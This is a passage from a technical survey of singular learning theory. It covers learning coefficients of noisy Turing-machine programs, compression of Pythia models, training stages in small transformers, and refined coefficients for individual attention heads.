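The mechanisms of a trained network are known only as far as researchers have worked them out. A hand-written program has no hidden mechanisms, so it should be a better test of whether the learning coefficient λ reflects structure. However, λ requires weights that vary smoothly, and a program's instructions are discrete. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) addressed this in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* by letting each instruction be uncertain. Daniel Murfet's post *Simple versus Short* (2024) uses the same idea to argue that λ depends on more than the number of parameters a program uses. *Programs as Singularities*, by Murfet and Will Troiani, develops the argument at length and is the strongest theoretical case so far for the structural reading.

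### From a program to a loss landscape

The programs are Turing machines, simple idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The construction has four steps:

1. A Turing machine has a table with one row for each combination of the symbol it is reading and its current internal state. The row has three entries: the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay.
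2. A universal machine stores this table on a separate tape and runs the program by looking up the matching row at each step.
3. Each entry becomes a set of probabilities. For example, an entry that used to be "write A" may become "write A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01". The universal machine draws a new value every time it uses the entry.
4. The universal machine runs for a fixed number of steps, and its final state is the answer. Each input now has some probability of a wrong answer.

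The misreading probabilities act as the weights. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows, and each row can be misread in five ways (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves), so the space has 30 dimensions. An ordinary program is the point where all 30 probabilities are zero. This point is a corner of the space because a probability cannot be negative.

To compute λ, Murfet and Troiani square the probability of a wrong answer and average the result over the inputs. This gives a polynomial in the misreading probabilities. Near a correct program, the usual loss lies between two constant multiples of this polynomial, provided every answer has some tiny chance of error to begin with. The loss and the polynomial therefore have the same λ.

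### Why correcting errors lowers the coefficient

Suppose a program depends on a single entry, which the universal machine misreads with probability p. If one misreading makes the answer wrong, the loss is p² and λ = ½. If the program instead does the computation three times and gives the majority answer, it fails only when at least two of the three readings are wrong, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. The loss is then about 9p⁴, so λ = ¼.

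| Program | Errors corrected | Loss for small p | Loss at p = 0.01 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0 | p² | 0.0001 | ½ |
| Best of three | 1 | about 9p⁴ | about 0.00000009 | ¼ |
| Best of five | 2 | about 100p⁶ | about 0.0000000001 | 1/6 |

All three programs depend on the entry and give the same answers when there are no errors, but they differ in how flat the loss is around them. The post proved that λ for such an entry is at most 1/(s + 2) if the program corrects s errors, so it is at most ⅓ for one error. The later paper improves the bound to 1/(2(s + 1)), which the programs in the table reach.

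A program that corrects errors can therefore have a lower coefficient than a shorter one. Suppose a program has 20 entries, the machine can misread each in one way, and any single misreading makes the program's answer to some input wrong. Its λ is 10. A longer version runs the same instructions three times and takes a vote, which needs six more entries. If the vote corrects any single misreading of the first 20 entries, each of those entries adds at most ¼ to λ. The six voting entries add at most ½ each, so λ is at most 8. The longer program has 30% more entries, but with enough data Bayesian learning would favor it.

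*Simple versus Short* draws the same conclusion. An entry that a program never uses adds nothing to the learning coefficient, so the posterior tends to favor short programs. But two programs of equal length and accuracy can have different coefficients if only one corrects errors.

### A program with thirty possible errors

*Programs as Singularities* also analyzes a complete program, which accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. The program moves right past any B's and switches from "reject" to "accept" when it finds an A. Murfet and Troiani ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters.

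Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change the answer by themselves. For instance, the program never starts on a blank square, so what it would write there in the first step makes no difference. Each of the other six can make at least one answer wrong. The most damaging is switching to "accept" while reading a B, which can make the answer wrong for every string that begins with B.

The loss curves quadratically in only four of the 30 directions, because some of the six harmful misreadings have the same effect. Three of them spoil only the string BA, and one of these can do so in twice as many ways as either of the others. Mathematically, one could raise the probability of one misreading and lower that of another so that their effects on BA cancel. Murfet and Troiani take such cancellations as a sign of non-trivial structure in the program. They also note that these directions lead out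 of the space of noisy programs, since the probabilities start at zero and cannot be negative.

That restriction affects λ. The loss (x + y)² has λ = ½ when x and y can take either sign. If neither can be negative, the settings with loss below ε form a triangle of area ε/2 instead of a long strip, and λ = 1. In the same way, each of the six harmful misreadings adds ½ to λ, for a total of 3. The other 24 add at most ¼ each, or at most 6 in total. The program's λ is therefore between 3 and 9, compared with a maximum of 15 for a space of this size.

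The same reasoning applies to any program without error correction, meaning one in which every harmful combination of misreadings includes at least one that is harmful by itself. For such a program, λ is exactly half the number of misreadings that are harmful by themselves, however the program is arranged.

The arrangement does appear elsewhere in the local geometry. Murfet and Troiani consider a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate instructions. An error in one branch cannot affect inputs that go to the other, so the Hessian has zeros wherever a row from one branch meets a column from the other. The two branches are visible in this pattern but not in λ. Twenty harmful misreadings give λ = 10 whether they all belong to one branch or are split between the two.

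### What is proved and what is conjectured

The main theorem in *Programs as Singularities* expresses each of the polynomial's Taylor coefficients around a program through counts of the error patterns that lead to a wrong answer. These coefficients describe the polynomial's shape near the program to every order, so that local shape has an exact computational meaning.

The result about error correction is narrower. If only d kinds of misreading are possible and the program corrects any combination of up to C of them, λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). But no program can correct every possible error, because a mistake in writing the final state comes too late to fix. The bound therefore applies only when errors are limited to a chosen set of entries. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about how error correction affects λ when every entry can fail. In the example with 20 entries, the longer program has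 the lower λ only because voting needs few extra entries.

The structural hypothesis is that the internal structure of Turing machines, and potentially of neural networks, is encoded in the local shape of the loss and may be discoverable from data. If so, Bayesian learning can assign higher probability to one internal arrangement than to another even when both predict equally well. The evidence consists of worked examples because there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare with the geometry. In the 2024 post, Murfet wrote that it was unclear how strong the connection is and described λ as one number derived from the local shape.

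The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognizes part of a program and looks up the result in a table instead of running it. Structure in that part would then not affect the loss. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect a program to have one natural geometry, independent of how a machine runs it. This is a version of the dependence on parameterization that Skalse criticized.

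They add that most ways of making programs smooth would show no deep relation between the loss and the program's structure. Their method shows one because each direction in the space corresponds to a meaningful error. This correspondence would need a separate argument for neural networks.

Voting over three runs lowers λ in the noisy programs because the universal machine draws a new value each time it uses an entry, so the runs fail independently. A change to a network's weight affects every use of that weight in the same way. If a network ran the same weights three times, all three runs would contain the same error, and a vote would not help. Keeping three separate copies of a circuit does not lower λ either. In the three-circuit example from the section on modular addition, where any two working circuits are enough, λ is ¾, compared with ½ for a single circuit with one weight.

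*Simple versus Short* suggests backup heads as another way networks might correct errors. These are attention heads in a transformer that take over when another head stops working. The post adds that nobody knows whether neural network training favors error correction.

### A code length for singular models

Error correction is one reason λ differs from program length, but λ does match length in another sense. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied how many bits it takes to transmit a dataset to someone who has the same model but not its weights. In a *two-part code*, the sender first describes a setting of the weights and then sends the data in a code based on that setting's predictions. The *redundancy* is the extra length compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data.

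They proved that, for n examples, there is a two-part code with redundancy

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The sender chooses from a finite list of distributions, spaced so that the nearest one costs only about 1/n extra per example. A finer list would take longer to describe without shortening the data much, and a coarser one would make the data longer. Distributions that fill a larger volume of weight space get shorter descriptions. As in the free-energy formula, the volume with loss within 1/n of the minimum sets the leading cost, λ log n. With 10,000 examples, each unit of λ adds about 13 bits.

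The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the model can match the true distribution exactly, and that no outcome has a probability close to zero. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full stretch of training text as one example.

The theorem does not say how many bits each weight of a trained network needs. For that, they give a less formal argument, which compares the volume of one cell of a grid with the volume of the region where the loss stays within a tolerance ε. With d weights, this gives

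bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

But a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend beyond the region. In the earlier example, where the loss is x² and y has no effect, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight for ε = 0.0001, but x needs 6.6 bits and y needs none. The total is correct only for a scheme that assigns bits according to which weight matters. Ordinary quantization, which rounds weights to a limited set of values, usually gives both the same precision.

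### Compressing Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A model that needs more values is harder to compress.

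They compared this number with the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) and repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | Models with a higher LLC need more values, almost in a straight line over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, less linear |
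| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Models with a higher LLC are mostly harder to compress, but the trend levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerate less noise |
| Random noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Results too uneven to compare |

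For the first method, straight lines explained at least 98% of the variation in the number of values needed. Urdshals and colleagues fitted each line only to the part of training where the relation looked linear, so this figure excludes some of the saved models. Other limits on the increase in loss gave similar curves.

Urdshals and colleagues regard the result as an independent check that the LLC estimates capture something meaningful in large transformers, where nobody knows the true coefficients. The check is weaker than the close fit makes it seem, because in most of the models both the estimated LLC and the number of values needed rose steadily during training. Anything else that rose steadily would also correlate strongly with either of them, and they found similar curves when they plotted the number of values against the training step. The two measurements are also similar, since one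 measures how much the loss rises when the weights move at random and the other measures how far one can round the weights before the loss rises by a set amount.

The absolute numbers do not fit the formula. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues list this as a serious problem with current estimates. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. That is less than 0.0001 bits even for the smallest model, while even a two-value grid uses one bit per weight. Part of the gap may come from the constant c in the volume law, which the formula leaves out. This constant depends on how steeply the loss rises, so at such a high tolerance steepness could matter more than λ.

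The estimates may also miss part of what a model has learned. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) split the patterns in text into stronger and weaker components and showed that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates do not respond to components below some threshold of strength. This threshold depends on the sampling temperature. Urdshals and colleagues used the same temperature for every model because the temperature recommended by theory made the sampling unstable.

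Even a perfect match between λ and compressibility would be evidence that λ measures how much information a network contains rather than how organized it is, because a memorized random table is also hard to compress.

### Error correction as a kind of degeneracy

The voting example does show that λ differs from a simple count of the parameters that matter. Adding the vote raises the number of entries in use from 20 to 26, while 2λ falls from 20 to at most 16. The original 20 instructions are the same in both versions. λ falls because of how the longer program combines their results, so in this case it depends on a relation between parts of the computation.

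However, the value of λ does not identify that relation. A program with 16 entries, no vote and no error correction has λ = 8, and the longer program could have the same λ. Very flat losses can also arise without error correction. In the polynomial networks that use the same weights in every layer, λ fell to 3/124 at a point where the network outputs only zero. λ adds all kinds of degeneracy into one total, whereas Murfet told AXRP that singular learning theory is mainly about weighing them against each other.

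Sensitivity to error correction is therefore better described as a finer measure of effective dimension than as a measure of organization. An entry counts for ½ if a single error in it does damage and for less if the program can recover. The counts of error patterns contain much more information about how the entries work together, but that information is in the full local shape of the loss, not in the learning coefficient alone.

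*Programs as Singularities* describes a second program, found by an automated search, that detects an A. It erases letters as it reads them and moves left after finding an A, whereas the first program leaves the tape unchanged and stays where it is. Murfet and Troiani compared the two for only one misreading, where λ is ½ for both. Computing the exact coefficients over all 30 dimensions would directly test whether λ distinguishes two different methods of computing the same function.

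## Stages of training in small transformers

In most of the Pythia models, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose steadily during training, but nobody knew which mechanisms were forming as it rose. In much smaller transformers, researchers can watch particular mechanisms form and compare them with the LLC curve.

Many of these mechanisms are *attention heads*. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token at every position. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information to the current position, mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. A *previous-token head* puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. An *induction head* continues sequences that have already appeared in the text.

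Suppose a text mentions someone called Zel Marn, and "Zel" appears again later. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at "Marn" that the token before it was "Zel". In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Zel" uses this record to attend to "Marn" and raises the probability that "Marn" comes next. This *induction circuit* works even for names that never occurred in the training data. It is a small example of organized structure because the second head depends on the first.

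### Five stages in a language model

For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about three million weights for 50,000 steps. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward layers. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero, which gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

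| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | common pairs of tokens (bigrams) | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | no significant change found | −0.34 | +1.8 |

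The descriptions in the table come from separate measurements. Around the end of LM1, the model's predictions were closest to the actual frequencies of token pairs. At about that time, removing the model's information about token positions began to increase the loss. During LM2, the model improved much more on common three- and four-token sequences than on ordinary text. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and the model's predictions late in a text became much better than those near its beginning.

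Other measurements fit the stage boundaries less neatly. In LM2, some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token, and the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to exchange information. Wang and colleagues later found that both induction heads formed in LM4, but several thousand steps apart. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5, although their method divided this stage into two in three of the five training runs.

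The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which started from different random weights, so the boundaries are unlikely to be just noise. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after finding the boundaries, and they do not claim to have found every important change. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, since nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

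### Why the LLC is not a count of mechanisms

The largest rise in the learning coefficient, 26.4, came while the model was learning bigrams, which a transformer can store in its input and output layers without attention heads. The next largest, 22.5, came in LM2, when the model was mainly memorizing longer sequences. LM3 and LM4, in which most of the induction circuit formed, together added about 7 of the total rise of 57.7. As with the random tables in the modular addition experiments, memorized data contributed more than an organized circuit.

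The estimate also fell during LM3, while the previous-token heads were forming and the loss was still improving. A count of mechanisms would have risen. But the fall was small. With the sampler's settings (nβ of about 22), it means that the increase in loss from randomly moving the weights shrank by only about 0.07.

The fall also seems to depend on those settings. Wang and colleagues increased nβ by about 30% and estimated the whole model's LLC on other kinds of data. The fall flattened out for children's stories, several human languages and computer code, but it was especially pronounced for scientific abstracts and continued into LM4. Wang and colleagues think the flattening is more likely due to the changed setting than to the data. Even a flat curve would not match a count of mechanisms, but it would be weaker evidence that the model became simpler in LM3.

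The LLC estimates come from sampled models with much higher loss than the trained model. If the LLC started near zero, the sampler's random moves at the end of training raised the loss by about 2.7. The loss had fallen by only 2.1 since LM1, so the sampled models had probably lost much of what the model learned after bigrams. The induction circuit lowered the loss by at most about 0.6 during LM3 and LM4. It might account for a larger share of the estimated LLC if the sampler stayed closer to the trained weights.

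Hoogland and colleagues saw another fall in the LLC between steps 400 and 900 of training a one-layer model, which has too few layers for the two-layer induction circuit. When the fall ended at step 900, the model's predictions best matched the bigrams, and it began to use token positions and learn longer sequences. The two-layer model had reached the same milestone during a pause in the LLC's rise.

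### What a fall might mean

The companion post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* associates rises in the LLC with new structure. It loosely describes falls as compression, in which a model discards information and moves towards a simpler algorithm that performs equally well. The post calls the fall in LM3 mysterious. That fall doesn't quite fit the description of compression, because the model's performance improved during LM3.

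Wang and colleagues interpret the LLC as the amount of information in the weights, measured in bits. Under this interpretation, a rise means the weights hold more information, some of which could be memorized inputs, and a fall is consistent with forgetting. Other researchers have described similar phases of training as memorization followed by forgetting, reorganization, compression or cleanup. Wang and colleagues prefer to avoid these terms because the terms' precise meaning is unclear.

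They suggest instead that a network may discard irrelevant information about its inputs. This idea rests on a theorem that uses measures similar to the LLC to set an upper limit on how much information a network's internal values can carry about the input. But this limit can fall even if the network keeps the same information.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of the heads' information that concerned simple token sequences began to fall around LM3. But much of the forgetting they documented happened later, while the LLC of the whole model was rising. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head did this instead. The LLC of the whole model does not show when information moves between heads in this way.

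### Larger falls in a regression network

Hoogland and colleagues found much larger falls in a transformer with about 50,000 weights, which they trained on linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weights in the sum, t, are hidden from the network and change from one sequence to the next. To predict y for a new x, the network has to estimate t from the earlier pairs.

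The network first learned to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best guess without looking at the earlier pairs. The LLC rose by 21.4 during this stage, then by another 149 as the network learned to use the pairs. Over the next two stages it fell by 56.4, about a third of the total rise. Predictions for typical inputs still improved slightly during the fall, but those for unusually large inputs got worse. The LLC finally rose by 3.6, which is less than the typical variation of 4.2 between repeated estimates.

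During the fall in λ, many weights in the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal values, shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because weights elsewhere stop affecting the output. In a simplified example, one scaling weight multiplies a value that feeds 64 separate outputs. If the network uses all 64 connections, they contribute 32 to λ. If the scaling weight is zero, the 64 weights after it can vary freely, and the contribution drops to ½.

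The final normalization layer is different because only one output matters after it. In the simplest case, λ is ½ whether or not the scaling weight is zero, as in the linear model y = abx. The estimate of λ could still fall there, since it gives very flat directions too little weight. Hoogland and colleagues add that the degeneracy would be exact only if the weights reached zero, and that other changes may have contributed. Their explanation concerns how many directions affect the output, so it fits the effective-dimension reading.

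Falls are also harder than rises to explain with the free-energy formula. If a solution has a lower λ and no higher loss, a Bayesian learner should, to leading order, prefer it from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the difference between Bayesian inference and ordinary training may be responsible, and they call a full explanation an open problem.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

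In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the regression task with two competing solutions. They chose the list t for each sequence from a fixed set of M lists of eight numbers, instead of drawing a new list every time.

The general solution is *ridge regression*, which fits t to the earlier pairs while pulling the estimate towards zero. It works for any list. The specialized solution averages the M known lists, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier pairs. At this task's noise level, a list that is off by 1 on a single example gets about 1/55 the weight of a list that is exactly right. The specialized solution has the lowest possible loss on the training lists, but the network has to store them all.

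Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sets of 1 to 32,768 lists, and one on an unlimited supply. With 128 lists or fewer, the trained networks behaved approximately like the specialized solution, and with 362 or more they behaved like the general one. With 16 to 128 lists, the networks first approached the general solution and later moved away from it, and their loss on unfamiliar lists fell and then rose. The turning point came at about step 2,570 with 16 lists and step 14,700 with 128.

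Carroll and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity:

- With few lists, the specialized solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so training goes straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, it has a lower loss but a higher LLC. Training first approaches the simpler general solution, then moves to the more accurate one.
- With many lists, it has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC, so training stays with the general solution.

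The estimates partly support this explanation. For networks that ended near the specialized solution, the LLC rose with the number of lists and passed the general solution's LLC at about the point where networks began to make the detour. But it leveled off above 32 lists. If the network stored every list exactly and each stored number added ½ to λ, going from 32 to 128 lists would increase λ by 384. Carroll and colleagues were surprised by the plateau and suggest that the networks may only approximate the specialized solution. The estimates for some of the networks with few lists are less reliable because the sampler had not fully settled.

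The specialized solution uses the same method however many lists there are, yet its LLC can be lower or higher than the general solution's. Near the crossing, the two solutions have about the same LLC despite using different methods, so the LLC alone cannot be used to determine which method a network uses. However, Carroll and colleagues identified the methods from the networks' predictions and did not work out the internal mechanisms.

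They also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate sets, it spiked around the time the networks left the general solution, as the explanation predicts. For larger intermediate sets, the spike was weaker or absent, even though the networks' behavior changed in the same way. Nearly all of this happened close to a late fall in every network's LLC, which may have hidden the spike.

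The trade-off also doesn't explain why networks with many lists never specialize, although a Bayesian learner eventually would. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including that the networks have limited capacity, train for too little time or lose the ability to change late in training, but they reach no firm conclusion.

### What turning points add

The value of the LLC is weak evidence of which mechanisms a model has. The language model has the same LLC at a point late in LM2 as at a point early in LM4, although the previous-token heads developed in between. Turning points in the LLC show when the balance of changes in the model shifts, so researchers might look for a new mechanism there. In the language model, they revealed stages that are hard to see in the loss.

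The LLC curve can reach a turning point before a mechanism has finished forming. If one part of a network adds 10 to the LLC while another becomes simpler and subtracts 10, the curve is flat even though both parts are still changing. A mechanism can also form without causing a turning point if its effect is small compared with other changes. This may have happened in Carroll and colleagues' networks with larger sets of lists.

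Other measures of the information in a network's weights could change direction at the same points in training, because learning a new mechanism usually changes how much the weights store. Hoogland and colleagues cite a study of another language model in which attention patterns that reflect grammar appeared at the same time as a spike in two measures of complexity. In their own regression network, however, statistics based on the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries. As in the quadratic networks, this is evidence for the LLC over simple measures of curvature, but not for the structural reading.

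A better test would use a transition in which the relations between mechanisms change more than the amount of information does. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a candidate. In its experiments, all the attention heads first focus on the most important positions in the input. Later, one head starts to learn a new pattern while the others compensate, and the heads gradually specialize. Researchers could compare the LLC with a separate measure of stored information during this process. If only the LLC had a turning point when the heads separated, that would be evidence that its turning points reflect how the heads are organized.

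## Attention heads: the coefficient of a single component

Changes in separate parts of a network can cancel out in the LLC of the whole model, so Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC to follow the parts separately. It restricts which weights can vary, changes the dataset, or does both.

### Freezing the rest of the network

The *weight-refined* LLC holds every weight outside one component at its trained value. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings of the component's own weights, close to the trained ones, that keep the loss within ε of its trained value. The weight-refined LLC is the limit of

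log₂ [V(ε) / V(ε/2)]

as ε shrinks to zero. This is the number of bits it takes to halve a small error by adjusting that component alone.

The *data-refined* LLC uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, while the network keeps the weights it learned from its original training data. Combining the two refinements gives, for example, the coefficient of one head on code.

Estimating the coefficient of a single head requires only a small change to the sampler. Wang and colleagues update only that head's weights at each sampling step and hold the rest of the network fixed. To measure the coefficient on a chosen dataset, they use that dataset both to compute the steps and to average the loss. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 3 means that random changes to the head raised the loss by 0.1 on average.

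The coefficients of separate parts do not generally add up to the coefficient of the parts combined. The table shows this for four losses in two weights, with the trained setting at x = y = 0. The last three are examples from Ji and colleagues.

| Loss | λ if only x varies | λ if only y varies | λ if both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| (x + y)² | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | ½ |
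| (y + x²)² | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

When the loss is x²y², either weight can keep it at zero by itself. Changing one weight has no effect while the other stays at zero, so each has a coefficient of zero. Two attention heads that back each other up could likewise each have a coefficient of zero, although the network needs one of them. A refined coefficient therefore describes a component given the rest of the network. Comparing the separate coefficients with the joint one gives some information about how the components are related that a single coefficient does not.

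### Sixteen heads and their types

Wang and colleagues studied the sixteen heads of the two-layer language model from the previous section. To test whether the coefficient reflects what a head does, they classified the heads without using it. They identified the previous-token and induction heads using existing scores based on where a head attends.

For the other heads, they replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset. They then searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program compared each of these tokens with four templates, in a fixed order: induction, brackets, phrases with gaps (such as "prevent … from") and unbroken phrases. The bracket template also covered quotation marks and paired words such as "neither … nor". They labelled each head with the template that fitted the most tokens.

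| Type | Heads in first layer | Heads in second layer | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | attends to the current token |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | complete memorized phrases or, in three heads, mainly brackets |

A *multigram* is a common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps. The multigram type includes every head that did not fit one of the other three types, so it is less clearly defined.

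The labels within it are also rough. Brackets made up 98% of the selected tokens for one second-layer head, but only 43% and 23% for the other two bracket heads. Wang and colleagues compiled part of the list of phrases with gaps by reading the heads' own tokens. They acknowledge that a pattern missing from their templates could explain some of the remaining tokens, so they also inspected the tokens by hand. The labels are less certain because of these weaknesses, but they still don't depend on the learning coefficient.

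### Matching the curves to the types

The coefficients of the sixteen heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with K-means, which divides them into a chosen number of clusters so that each curve is close to its cluster's average. They reported that the clusters matched the types of head.

In the second layer, the clusters closely match the hand classification. With two clusters, the algorithm separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering algorithms gave consistent results. The chance of picking the two induction heads by choosing two of the eight heads at random is 1 in 28. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs, one of which contained the two bracket heads. The hand classification showed no obvious difference between the other two pairs.

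The match is weaker in the first layer, where neither two nor three clusters reproduced the three types exactly. With two clusters, one multigram head fell in the same cluster as the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either this multigram head or the current-token head separated from that cluster, depending on the algorithm.

The misplaced head had an unusual history. Around step 8,500, it spread its attention over the spaces between earlier words, and it later became an ordinary multigram head. Since its curve covers all of training and its label describes only the end, clustering the curves can separate two heads that now do the same kind of work but developed differently.

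Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves in each layer. Before clustering, they joined two curves for each head end to end, one from ordinary text and one from code. The clusters therefore depend on both curves, and part of the information about a head's type may come from the code.

### Memorizing heads rank above heads with simple rules

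By the end of training, the second-layer heads with simple rules had low coefficients. These were the induction heads and the main bracket head, which closes whatever bracket or quotation mark is open. The heads with high coefficients completed many different phrases. One of them handled expressions common in news articles, such as "Associated Press".

Wang and colleagues also counted the distinct patterns among each multigram head's 1,000 selected tokens. Heads with more patterns tended to have higher final coefficients. We would expect this if the coefficient measures an amount of information, because a multigram head has to store something more for every new phrase, whereas an induction head applies the same weights to any name.

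The count is limited evidence. The second layer has only six multigram heads, and the count covers the variety of a head's most important predictions rather than everything it has memorized. A pure bracket head could also hardly have a high count, because the program counted brackets as pairs of an opening and a closing token, and few such pairs exist. Still, the count comes from ablation and text, so its agreement with the coefficient is informative.

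If the coefficient measured organized structure, this order would be reversed. An induction head is half of a circuit, yet its coefficient is lower than that of a head that stores many unrelated phrases. Similarly, in modular addition, large enough random tables had higher coefficients than Fourier circuits. Here, though, the heads are parts of the same network, trained on the same data, so differences in task or architecture cannot explain the result.

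A head's final coefficient also doesn't show which rule the head follows. Induction and bracket matching both go with low coefficients, though they are different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues write that they could not have confidently clustered the heads without following the coefficients over training. The final values mainly rank the heads by how much they store, while the evidence for each head's type comes from the shape of its coefficient curve over training and from comparisons between datasets.

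### Two induction heads on computer code

On ordinary text, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training. To distinguish them, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficients again on code from GitHub. They expected higher values for induction heads, because variable names and pieces of syntax often repeat in code, and lower values for heads that had memorized phrases rare in code. The estimates matched both predictions. One of the two induction heads also had a much higher value than the other, which suggested that it had specialized in code.

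They checked this by ablating each head and reading the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. The passages for the head with the higher value contained more punctuation and special characters. This supports the idea that the heads had different specialties, although the evidence comes from reading selected examples.

The curves on code also suggested that this head formed later, since its coefficient peaked after the other's. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap reflects how well the model uses earlier text, which is the main function of induction heads. When they ablated either induction head, the remaining gap developed at about the time the other head's coefficient peaked. This is stronger evidence than the selected passages, because the curves predicted the timing of a separately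 measured change.

The exact learning coefficient may not differ between the two heads. Ji and colleagues show that two datasets must have the same exact coefficient if both contain the same inputs and no input is more than some fixed number of times as common in one as in the other. If the loss measures departures from the trained network's own predictions, the loss on one dataset then lies between two constant multiples of the loss on the other, so the exponent λ is the same.

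Repeated names are more common in code than in prose, but under this condition a change in frequency affects only the steepness of the loss. Steepness still affects the estimate. Wang and colleagues set the localization strength to 200, so with nβ at 30, a direction gets half its full weight when its curvature is about 6.7. If switching to code raises a direction's curvature from 2 to 4, its contribution rises from 0.12 to 0.19, even though the number of directions that affect the loss has not changed. The separation of the two heads may therefore show which head's weights matter more for code, which would be a real difference in function but would not require a difference in effective dimension.

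Weights trained on a mixture of texts may not be the best ones for code alone. If a better setting for code lies nearby, some random moves lower the loss, which reduces the estimate. According to a formula from Ji and colleagues, a direction of curvature 1 contributes nothing at these sampler settings if its best value for code is about 0.13 away from its trained value, and contributes negatively if the distance is greater. This could explain some of the low values for multigram heads on code.

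Researchers have since used susceptibilities to compare datasets in a similar way. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on grids in which a chain of occupied sites connects the bottom to the top. They measured how the model would respond to a small change in the density of occupied sites, and looked separately at sites that had to be occupied for the chain to exist. The results suggested that sparse grids make the rule about chains easier to learn. When they retrained the model with more sparse grids, it learned to produce connected chains sooner. This confirmed a prediction about which data teach a particular ability, but the prediction came from susceptibilities, not from the learning coefficient of a component.

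### A circuit that the curves helped to find

Wang and colleagues used a third kind of data in the strongest example of how refined coefficients can help uncover structure. They trained a one-layer language model and measured how far the two-layer model's predictions differed from those of the one-layer model. A one-layer model can learn many short phrases but cannot combine heads in successive layers, so a head's coefficient on this measure should reflect the simple patterns the head stores.

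The coefficients on this measure and on ordinary text were similar early in training, but they diverged around the third stage, when the share of simple patterns began to fall. This was expected for the previous-token and induction heads, which were developing other functions. But the first-layer multigram heads also had some of the largest relative declines, even though ablation indicated that they mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

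Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were giving up simple phrases in order to help second-layer heads with more complicated ones. They tested this in three ways:

- They ablated one of the first-layer heads at different times. At step 8,500, it helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, these no longer appeared among its most affected tokens, and the head was mainly important for brackets.
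- They used *path patching*, which replaces a signal only on its way to one particular component. When they replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only where they fed the main bracket head of the second layer, the loss on nested brackets rose. The effect appeared at about the time they had predicted. For brackets without nesting, it was small by the end of training.
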